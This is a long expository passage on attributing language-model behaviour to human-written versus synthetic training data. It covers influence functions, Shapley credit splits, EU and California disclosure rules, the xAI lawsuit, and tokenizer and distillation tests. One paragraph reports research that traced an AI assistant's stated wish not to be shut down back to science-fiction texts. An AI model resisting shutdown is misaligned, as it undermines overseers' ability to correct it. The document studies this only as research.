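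## Measuring which data shaped the model

A group of training data has influenced a model if the model would behave differently without it. Measuring influence means comparing two models, one trained on the whole corpus and one trained on everything except the group G. For any behaviour that an analyst can score with a number f, such as accuracy on a mathematics test or the probability of a particular answer,

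influence of G = f(trained on everything) − f(trained on everything except G)

If a model scores 70 when trained with a set of rephrased pages and 68 when trained without them, the pages have an influence of 2 points on that score. A set of training data can contain a trillion tokens and have no influence, or a negative one if the model scores higher without it.

### Retraining without the group

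The direct way to get the second score is to train the second model. For a frontier model, this would roughly double the training cost to learn about a single group of data, so researchers do it with small models.

Removing a group of training data to measure its effect requires some care. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies a small model that makes predictions from tables and learns entirely from synthetic tasks. The researchers fixed the set of tasks before training, because a generator that kept producing new ones could have replaced whatever they removed. Removing a group also shrinks the corpus, which may hurt the model whatever the group contained. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, controls for this by comparing the removal of 60,000 influential sentences with the removal of 60,000 random ones of the same length and similar word frequency.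 A test on K2-Horizon would need the same control, since removing its estimated 15 trillion model-written tokens would leave only a third of the corpus.

When there are many groups of data, it takes less compute to train many small models on different mixtures. In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) trained 512 models with 30 million parameters each on mixtures of 24 web topics. In each mixture, nearly every topic was either absent or at its maximum permitted share, and they used linear regression to estimate how much each topic added to the score. With 288 finer categories, estimates from the 30-million-parameter models almost perfectly ranked the results of models two to three times larger. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, but the same method would work with "human-written" and "model-generated" as categories.

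### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from one trained model, with no retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model with parameters θ, trained on N documents, and ask what would happen if one document z counted slightly more in the average training loss. The best values of the parameters would shift a little, and the behaviour f would shift with them. The rate of that shift is

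I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated shift large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it rises steeply.
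- ∇f gives the rate at which the behaviour changes with each parameter.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

Removing the document reduces its weight by 1/N, so the estimated change in f is −I(z)/N. Suppose a one-parameter model has ∇L = −4, H = 2 and ∇f = 3. The influence is −3 · ½ · (−4) = 6, so removing the document from a corpus of a million documents would lower f by about 0.000006. If the loss curved ten times as sharply, the effect would be a tenth as large.

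The Hessian has a row and a column for every model parameter. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to compute. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

The formula also assumes that training has found a unique minimum of the loss, but developers stop training language models well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit a given document better while keeping its parameters and outputs close to what they are now. They expect such scores to miss large reorganisations of the model during training. If human text gave a model its basic concepts early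 on, the scores might not reveal it.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of its tests. The paper attributes this to approximation errors, incomplete training and the way influence functions are defined, since a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

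### Gradient similarity and text search

The simplest way to avoid the Hessian is to compare the gradients for the document and the answer without it. Their similarity is high when training on the document would push the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) refined this idea into a tool called TrackStar. It compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, applies a low-compute approximation of the Hessian and scales all gradients to the same length, so that a few documents with huge gradients don't rank at the top of every list. TrackStar does this once per document and can reuse the results for any later question. The researchers applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens.

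Text search takes even less computation. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words, and doesn't use the model. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more. Some of these passages never stated the fact and only reinforced a name or a type of answer. Finding a human-written page that contains a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the answer from that page.

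### What researchers have traced

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages mostly just shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". The larger model seems to have drawn on human stories with a similar theme. But the researchers searched only part of the pretraining corpus and left out the assistant's fine-tuning data, which might have mattered more.

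*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared how pretraining documents influence factual recall and mathematical reasoning. It ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, using 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others too, often because they explained the method or implemented it in code. The models had apparently learned procedures from many documents.

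For mathematical questions, the question-and-answer site StackExchange supplied about ten times as many of the documents ranked most influential as its share of the corpus would predict. An analyst could count human-written and model-generated documents in the same way. But StackExchange was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely, so such a count doesn't give a source's net contribution. The ranking covered only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking the full corpus for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining.

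None of this shows that the tools find the right documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checking whether three attribution methods pointed to those sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, partly because related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" also ranked highly. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

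Facts were also surprisingly hard to remove. For facts with enough support in the main training corpus, deleting the supporting sentences reduced accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Some answers improved. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model could stop confusing it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital.

Tests that retrain models to check the influence of pretraining data are still small. *STRIDE* (2026) tests whether influence scores predict how models behave when trained on different parts of a corpus, using 256 subsets of the data. Its largest model had 1.38 billion parameters and trained on 18.2 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the K2-Horizon corpus. At that size, a simple word-matching method had a correlation of 0.09 with the actual results, and *STRIDE* reports doing better than all earlier methods. Other recent work studies larger models but uses much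 less data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only their fine-tuning data, and *LoRIF* (2026) leaves validation at true pretraining scale to future work.

### Human-written and model-generated data as groups

No published study appears to have measured how much of a large language model's behaviour comes from human-written data and how much from model-generated data, though a few experiments come close.

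*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) measured the influence of 1,000 ordinary web samples and 1,000 rephrased ones. The influence scores of the rephrased samples varied less. This suggests that rephrased pages are more interchangeable, but it doesn't show which group contributed more.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison from the mid-training of Steerling-8B. The developers tried 10-billion-token runs with original web pages, with questions and answers that a model had written from those pages, and with a mixture of the two. The average benchmark score rose from 37.3% before mid-training to 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. Original pages did slightly better on general knowledge and mathematics, while synthetic text did better on a programming test by only about three problems. The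 developers chose the original pages.

These scores can't be converted into shares of credit for human and synthetic text. All three runs used the same mathematical data, which may explain much of the improvement, and the mixture had the same token budget as the others, so adding synthetic text meant removing human text. Niklaus and colleagues also tested whether models still need original web pages alongside rephrased ones, but that test is about which mixture works best. Dividing the credit requires a run on both full datasets combined and a run on each alone.

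### Dividing the credit

Suppose that a developer had all of these runs and got the following scores. The numbers are invented.

| Training data | Score | Score if synthetic data needs human data to exist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Human only | 80 | 80 |
| Synthetic only | 60 | 0 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

The first method, leave-one-out, measures the influence of each dataset by removing it. In the middle column, removing the human data lowers the score from 90 to 60, an influence of 30. Removing the synthetic data lowers it from 90 to 80, an influence of 10. The split is therefore 75% human and 25% synthetic. The method's weakness is that the two influences add up to only 40 of the model's 90 points. Either dataset could have supplied the other 50 points by itself, so removing just one of them doesn't lower the score by those points.

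The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, accounts for the overlap by averaging what each dataset contributes across every order in which the datasets could be added. If the human data is added first, it contributes 80 and the synthetic data contributes 10. If the synthetic data is added first, it contributes 60 and the human data contributes 30. The averages are (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 for human data and (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 for synthetic data, which splits the total of 90 into 61% and 39%.

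*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make this rule attractive: the values add up to the total, equivalent sources receive equal credit, a source that contributes nothing receives none, and values can be added across tasks. The drawback is that the number of runs grows quickly, because n groups have 2ⁿ combinations. The seven categories in the K2-Horizon ledger would need 128 scores. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders instead of trying them all.

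The last column instead assumes that the synthetic data was made from the human data, so removing the human data removes both and "synthetic only" scores 0. Human data still contributes 80 when it comes first, but now contributes 90 when it comes second, for an average of 85. Synthetic data contributes 0 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, for an average of 5, so the split becomes 94% human to 6% synthetic.

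The trained models are the same in both cases. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) explains the difference by saying that synthetic data has two histories, how it was generated and how it affected the model, and that attribution is ambiguous without the first. A developer who already has both datasets and wants to know what each is worth should use the 61/39 split. The 94/6 split measures what would be left if the human text had never existed, assuming that none of the synthetic data could have come from anywhere else.

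### Why there is no single share

The split also depends on which behaviour is measured. A model's skill at competition mathematics might come mostly from generated solutions, and its knowledge of slang mostly from forum posts. In *LinMix*, the topics that most improved scores on a common-sense test were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content, which would be an odd choice of training data for a coding model. Anyone reporting an influence share should therefore name the behaviour, just as they should name the training stages when reporting a token share.

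An analyst also can't measure the influence of a group of documents by adding up their individual scores. Influence functions are additive, but *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this comes from the approximation and doesn't hold when the model is actually retrained. Synthetic data makes the problem worse because a developer may rephrase one page ten times. Removing any one version would change almost nothing, so each would have an influence near zero, but removing all ten could erase what the model learned from the page.

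Jiao and Xiong assembled groups of rephrased pages with nearly equal average scores for the individual documents, and found that the effects of training on whole groups varied much more than those averages. Choosing groups by their joint effect improved results on free-form tasks by 16.9% over the starting model, compared with 4.7% for random groups. But most of that lead came from a single reading test, and with groups twice as large the improvements were about 9% and 7%. The evidence that group effects differ is stronger than the evidence that choosing groups by those effects helps much.

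The order of the training data also matters. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they first trained on abstract data produced by simple algorithms. The same data might have helped less at the end of training. The influence formula doesn't account for this because it treats the corpus as an unordered collection. In many frontier models, synthetic data is concentrated in the later stages, so a comparison of human and synthetic data is partly a comparison of early and late training. For a related reason, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that have influenced a model most may not be the best ones to train it on next.

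### Tokens, compute and influence compared

| | Tokens | Compute | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Size of each source, number of passes and who wrote it | The same, plus model size and the length and number of rollouts | The data, a chosen behaviour, and either retraining or the model's gradients |
| What it misses | Differences in cost and effect between tokens | How much the model learned from each operation | Behaviours that nobody tested, and effects that small models or local approximations don't show |
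| Question it answers | How much of the training text did people write? | How much of the training work went into human text? | What would the model do differently without the human text? |
| Human share for the K2-Horizon flagship, strict rule | About 34% of pretraining | About 31% with a trillion assumed rollout tokens | No estimate |

A developer could start to fill the last cell without a frontier-sized run. It could train separate small models on the human-written part of a corpus, the synthetic part and both together, then score them on several behaviours and report a split for each. That would work for pretraining, but reinforcement learning is harder to include because the model generates its own rollouts. A model trained without human text would produce different rollouts, or might never solve a task, so the effects of the human data and the rollouts could not be tested separately.

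## What disclosure laws and outside tests reveal about closed models

Closed laboratories do not volunteer the details needed to measure the human share by tokens, compute or influence. Two laws now require them to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act has required a public summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law, AB 2013, has required a similar notice since January 2026. Both laws make developers disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not how much.

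### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This also applies to free and open-source models. Developers must write the summary on a European Commission form, cover every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning, and publish it no later than the model's release in the EU.

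Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000, so it would cover both phi-1.5's dataset of 30 billion tokens and Olmo 3's corpus of almost 6 trillion. K2-Horizon and Trinity Large would fall in the top box, which has no upper limit. Developers may instead give an approximate size in another unit.

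The size refers to the data after cleaning and before training, so repeated passes through a source apparently don't count. Developers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which could include rollouts a model generates during reinforcement learning. So even an exact size might differ a good deal from the number of tokens the model trained on.

Synthetic data has its own section, in which the developer must state:

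- whether it created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it
- whether the data consists of text, images, audio or video
- the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, with links to their own summaries where these exist
- information about any other generators, including its own unreleased models

If the model that generated the data is not on the market, the developer may also have to describe that model's training data in general terms. Without this rule, a company could train a private model on scraped books, train a public model on the private model's output, and leave the books out of the public model's summary.

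As more companies complete the form, readers could link the summaries to see which models generated training text for which others, but not how much. The Commission does not require developers to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources", which it treats as commercially sensitive, and the synthetic-data section has no field for a token count. Developers can voluntarily give one under "additional comments".

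The section also doesn't cover exactly the tokens that models wrote. It includes feedback from a model during reinforcement learning, although that model may only score answers and write none of the training text. Conversations with a chatbot go under user data, but the form's examples there are "user input and prompts", so it is unclear where the chatbot's replies belong. Human feedback and labels commissioned by the developer go under "other sources".

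#### Clues in the other sections

The form's section on public datasets can give a lower limit for the model-written share of a developer's public-dataset text. Developers must name every public dataset that supplies more than 3% of that text. Suppose a developer names Nemotron-CC 2.1 and used a selection like the K2 Team's, which was at least 85% synthetic. At least 0.03 × 0.85, or about 2.6%, of the developer's public-dataset text would then be model-written. This limit is of little use for estimating the share in the whole corpus, because the form does not give the proportion of the corpus that came from public datasets.

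Developers must also list the web domains they scraped, or at least the top 10% by amount of content. Small companies may stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Researchers could run a detector on pages from these domains, as they have done with Common Crawl, to estimate how much of the scraped text came from chatbots. The form also gives the collection period, so researchers could rule out chatbot text in anything collected before late 2022. They would still have to guess how many tokens came from each domain and which pages survived the developer's filters.

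That would be better than applying a whole-web average to a closed model, but it would only cover text the developer found online. If most of the model-written text came from the developer's own generators, the list of domains would not help.

#### Deadlines, the Omnibus and fines

Companies with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for them. They may omit information that they can't find, or that would be disproportionately difficult to find, if they explain why. Older models may have generated training data for newer ones, so a newer model's summary could refer to an older model whose own summary is incomplete or not published until 2027.

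In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments delayed the rules for many high-risk systems and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They apparently did not change the duty to publish training summaries. The reference site Your AI Reference reports that the Omnibus does not amend the core obligations for general-purpose models. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* adds that lawmakers kept the Article 53 timetable even though the industry had asked for more time.

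These duties had applied to new models for a year when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the date the law blog wrongly gives as the deadline. Since then, the AI Office can check whether a company filled in the form correctly, demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a company trained on particular works.

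A company seems to meet this part of the form if it ticks the synthetic-data box and names the models that generated the data, whether models wrote 1% of its data or 90%. Stricter enforcement could make the answers more reliable, but it would not show what percentage of the data is synthetic. To get that figure, the Commission would have to change the form, which it can do when it reviews how the form works in practice.

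### California's single question

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to people in California. Developers had to post their first training-data notices by 1 January 2026, and must post one before each new release or substantial update. The text of the act in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items for the notice, the last of which is whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Developers may explain why they needed the synthetic data but don't have to, so a simple "yes" seems to be enough. The act also doesn't require them to name what generated the data.

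The act defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rephrased web pages fit this definition well. A model's solution to a mathematics problem fits less well, because the seed is a question and the solution need not resemble it. Reinforcement learning rollouts fit less well for the same reason. A developer that read the definition literally could perhaps say it had not used synthetic data generation, even after training on a lot of model-written reasoning, though this would be risky.

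Another item requires the number of "data points" in the datasets, which the developer may give in "general ranges". In principle, this could produce a share if a developer listed synthetic datasets separately. Suppose its notice gives 1 to 10 billion synthetic documents and 10 to 100 billion documents by people. The synthetic share is smallest with 1 billion synthetic and 100 billion human documents, and largest with 10 billion of each:

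1 / (1 + 100) = 1%

10 / (10 + 10) = 50%

Even this range would be a share of documents rather than tokens. If the average synthetic document were three times as long as the average human one, synthetic documents would make up 75% of the tokens at the upper end of the range. The act also doesn't define "data point", so one company could count documents and another could count tokens.

### What the companies have disclosed

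OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is one of the more informative documents from a closed laboratory. It puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists models that generated some of it. It also lists several human sources, so the data is not all synthetic.

These facts are consistent with almost any synthetic share. If OpenAI used 11 trillion tokens, the share would be 0.1% if it generated 11 billion of them and 99% if it generated 10.9 trillion. The table shows how much more an outsider would have to know. Its numbers after the first row are invented.

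| What the outsider knows | Possible synthetic share of text |
|---|---|
| Total above 10 trillion tokens | Above 0%, below 100% |
| The same, with 4 trillion synthetic tokens | Above 0%, below 40% |
| Total between 10 and 40 trillion, with 4 trillion synthetic | 10–40% |
| Total of 20 trillion, with 4 trillion synthetic | 20% |

Publishing only the number of synthetic tokens would be of limited use because the highest range has no upper limit. A percentage would be simpler and more informative.

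Using figures from open models to narrow the range would depend entirely on an assumption about how much human-written text OpenAI has. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus contains roughly 7 trillion human-written tokens under the strict rule. If OpenAI had the same amount and a total above 10 trillion, more than 30% of its text would not be human-written. But OpenAI also has human-written text from private sources. If it had 10 trillion human-written tokens, that lower limit would fall to zero.

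OpenAI's California notice is broader than its EU summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the notice groups the data for all the company's systems into sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. xAI's notice also uses broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties, according to the same article. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 confirms the use of synthetic data from other models but gives no total for outsiders to calculate from.

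The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A company could score high without disclosing what share of its training data humans wrote, because the index awards points for answering particular questions.

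### The lawsuit against California

xAI challenged AB 2013 before the first notices were due. It sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. xAI claimed that its datasets are trade secrets and valuable "precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint.

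In January, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued. xAI argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. It noted that the act never defines a "dataset" or how general a "high-level" summary may be.

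On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction, PPC Land (2026) reported. He treated the notices as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as an injunction requires. His order criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

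xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI.

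The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so a ruling would not settle whether it is constitutional. AB 2013 sets no penalties, but a state assembly committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it.

### Is the data mixture a trade secret?

xAI argues that rivals could copy a good source of data as soon as they knew about it. Its example is legal text. Many developers might download court decisions from the courts' own websites, while one also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, and gets a better model as a result. If the developer had to name that source, others could collect the same text and its advantage would be gone. xAI makes the same argument about the size of its datasets, its methods of cleaning them and the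 way it combines public and private data.

The argument for keeping data mixtures secret has some merit. The K2 Team and other open developers report that the choice of data makes a large difference to results, so a company that spent money finding a good mixture has a reason to hide it. The European Commission accepts part of this argument, since it left the exact mixture out of its form.

Supporters of disclosure reply that trade secrets can justify some limits on disclosure but not withholding everything. While the EU was preparing its rules, Open Future (2024) argued that companies should not use trade secrets as a "blanket justification" where there are legitimate reasons to publish. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the California notice to an ingredient label, which does not give away the recipe. California's lawyers add that xAI has not identified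 a specific secret that the law would make it publish.

The state also argues that the notices serve "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026). A group of AI researchers and two organisations told the appeals court that hidden training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", among other problems, according to *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (MLex, 2026). A contaminated model has seen test questions during training, so its score exaggerates its ability. Synthetic data carries this risk too, because a generator trained on the questions could reproduce them in new wording.

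Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, cited in the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, see a weakness in xAI's case because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply with the law. Their compliance suggests that a company can meet the law's requirements without revealing sensitive details, but only if California accepts general notices like theirs as sufficient. xAI also posted a general notice as a precaution and told the court that the state might demand more.

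The notices are also less informative than the comparison with food labels suggests. A US food label lists ingredients in order of weight, so a shopper can see whether there is more sugar than flour. Neither law requires developers to rank their sources.

xAI's argument is strongest for the names of unusual sources and much weaker for the human share. If a company reported that models wrote between 25% and 50% of its training tokens, a rival would not learn which websites it used, which questions it gave its generators or how it filtered the answers. xAI would probably object anyway, because it counts the mixture among its secrets. Still, a broad range would tell the public far more about the human share than the present forms do, at little cost to the company.

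### What a tokenizer reveals

Some evidence about training data comes from models' tokenizers, which many developers publish even when they keep everything else secret. Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that a common kind of tokenizer preserves information about the mixture of text that the developer used to build it.

To build such a tokenizer, a program starts with single characters or bytes and counts how often each pair occurs side by side in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so researchers can tell which pair was most frequent at each step. This limits the possible mixtures of text in the sample.

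Suppose the sample contained only human-written and model-written text, and four pairs had the following invented frequencies per thousand in each kind of text.

| Pair | Human-written text | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

Let h be the human share. If the program merged A when B was also available, A must have been at least as frequent in the mixture:

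6h + 3(1 − h) ≥ 2h + 5(1 − h)

This gives h ≥ 1/3. If it later merged C when D was available, then

h + 5(1 − h) ≥ 3h + 2(1 − h)

which gives h ≤ 3/5. The human share of the sample was therefore between 33% and 60%. A real tokenizer supplies a huge number of such comparisons. Since the analyst has to estimate the frequencies from other text, some of them will conflict, and the method looks for the mixture that violates them least.

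Hayase and colleagues used this method to estimate the proportions of different languages and of computer code. It works for that because the common letter pairs in Russian, English and Python are very different. Human and model-written English, however, mostly share the same common pairs. If pair A is more frequent than pair B in both kinds of text, the program merges A first whatever the mixture, so the order of those merges doesn't help the analyst estimate the proportions. Chatbots use certain headings and punctuation marks more often than people do, which might leave a few useful merges, but probably not enough to calculate a precise share.

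The result would also describe only the text used to build the tokenizer, which is usually a sample and can have a different mixture from the training data. Developers can keep the same tokenizer for several generations of models, so even a perfect estimate might show only what a developer was using some years ago. It would also leave out the later stages of training, where much of the synthetic data enters. Tokenizers are therefore very weak evidence about the share of text written by humans, though they are good evidence about languages and code.

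### Traces of another model's style

A model trained on another model's text also picks up that model's habits, which outsiders can look for in its answers. The K2 Team found, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B ended 73% of its programming exercises with "Good luck!" Outsiders could use a habit like this to estimate how much of a model's training data came from another model.

Suppose that people end 3% of their exercises this way and that a closed model does so in 24% of cases. If the closed model had simply learned to match the average of its training data, the share s of exercises by GPT-OSS-120B would satisfy

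0.24 = 0.73s + 0.03(1 − s)

This gives s = 30%. The same calculation corrects for detector errors in web surveys. Here the phrase acts as a crude detector.

The 30% would be a share of programming exercises, which might be a tiny part of the corpus. It is also valid only if the model reproduces the average of its data, which is a reasonable assumption after pretraining but not after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A few thousand fine-tuning examples could make a habit much more common, and a reward for shorter answers could remove it. The K2 Team deleted the phrase before training, so this method would give a share near zero for K2-Horizon even though the team used the exercises.

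Traces of another model in a closed model's output are more useful for identifying the source model than for measuring how much of the training data it wrote. They may not show how its text got into that data. A model that calls itself another company's chatbot may have trained directly on that chatbot's answers, only on web pages that quote them, or on a public synthetic dataset that many developers use.

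### Statistical tests for distillation

A more careful test of whether one model learned from another's outputs compares their answers to questions that have many equally good answers, such as what to name a fictional town. Independent models should agree fairly rarely. If the first model agrees with the second more often than comparable models do, it may have learned from the second model's outputs.

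Suppose that comparable models give the teacher's answer to 10% of 1,000 such questions and the suspect gives it to 16%. Random variation in the result would have a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points

The suspect model's result of 16% is more than six standard deviations above the expected 10%, so chance is a very poor explanation. With only 100 questions, 16% would be two standard deviations above the expected rate and much less convincing.

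The strength of the evidence depends on both the number of questions and the teacher's influence. Agreement of 12% on 10,000 questions would be as convincing as 16% on 1,000. A tiny probability of coincidence can therefore result from asking many questions, even if the teacher wrote only a small part of the training data.

The result also depends on the choice of comparison models. If the suspect model and the teacher both trained on NVIDIA's synthetic web pages and the comparison models didn't, the suspect could agree with the teacher more often because of that shared data, even if it never trained on the teacher's outputs.

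A watermark would give clearer evidence. If the teacher model's owner hid a statistical signal in its outputs, the owner could look for traces of that signal in the suspected student model's answers. Other models would be unlikely to produce those traces by accident. However, a student trained on rephrased outputs might not preserve the signal, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that the student wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

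Researchers would need to calibrate any of these tests before using it to estimate what share of a model's training data came from a teacher model. They could train a series of models with 10%, 30% and 50% of their data from the teacher, measure how closely each one agrees with the teacher, and compare the results with those of the model being tested. The comparison would be valid only if the models in the series resembled the tested model in their other data, size and later training. Outsiders know almost none of this about a closed frontier model, and they could not afford to train the series at full size.

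The tests also work worst when a company generates training data with its own earlier models, which may be the most common case. OpenAI says it did this for GPT-6 Astra. Successive models from one company probably share much of their human-written data and many training methods, so they would resemble each other even without synthetic data. An outsider would need a version of GPT-6 Astra trained without the synthetic data to tell how much of the resemblance that data caused.

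Companies sometimes accuse rivals of training on their models' outputs without permission. The main question is whether this happened, so a test that detects a small amount of distillation can be enough. The accuser's records may be better evidence of how much was taken. If accounts connected to a rival had received 50 billion tokens of output, the rival could have taken no more than that through those accounts. That amount would be 0.3% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus, but 15% of a fine-tuning stage as large as the K2 flagship's.

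## Data that rests on a generator model alone

Much of the model-written text in open training recipes has never passed an outside test of correctness. Developers discard generations that are garbled or cut off, but they don't check the rest against an independent source. This text gets its content from the generator and whatever seed the developer supplied, so it can be called generator-grounded data.

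Controlled experiments show that training on such data can bring gains over training on web text alone. It isn't obvious why, since a rephrased page contains at best what was already on the page. The size of the gains depends heavily on the kind of text, the amount of human writing mixed in and how the researchers measure success.

### How the pipelines work

After having a generator rephrase web pages, developers discard obviously defective outputs and shuffle the rest with ordinary web text. The prompt determines the style. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a team led from Meta used one prompt for clear prose in the style of Wikipedia and another for a conversation of questions and answers. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example of the question-and-answer format, in which the generator turns a sentence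 about where and when the Delphi method was developed into a question about the method's origin and a short answer.

Generated textbooks start from much less source text. The Meta team took keywords and outlines from web pages and had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write chapters of about 450 tokens for different audiences.

Repetition is the main practical difficulty with so little to start from, because a model that receives the same request many times writes similar things. *K2-Horizon* describes a remedy for programming exercises. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 reference programs, 20 to 30 lines of unrelated real code, and random settings for the exercise's difficulty, style and subject. The team generated 259 million exercises this way, and even two on the same concept shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences.

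A generator can also write new documents based on the relations between existing ones. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained an ordinary language model on a fixed collection of web documents. They then searched the collection for pairs on similar subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained the model to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, they gave it documents from the collection and saved what it wrote. Given a forum post about San Diego coffee houses, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's.

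The researchers explain the method with a hidden concept c that two related documents, d₁ and d₂, share. The probability of the second document given the first is then

p(d₂ | d₁) = Σ p(d₂ | c) · p(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. The model has to infer from the forum post what it is about and then write something else on that subject. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it never sets this task. The formula is an idealisation, since nobody knows how documents on the web really come about.

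Reasoning traces have the simplest pipeline. For its mathematics problems, the K2 Team discarded only outputs that did not finish within 15,500 tokens or that contained stray control markers.

### Why text without new facts can help

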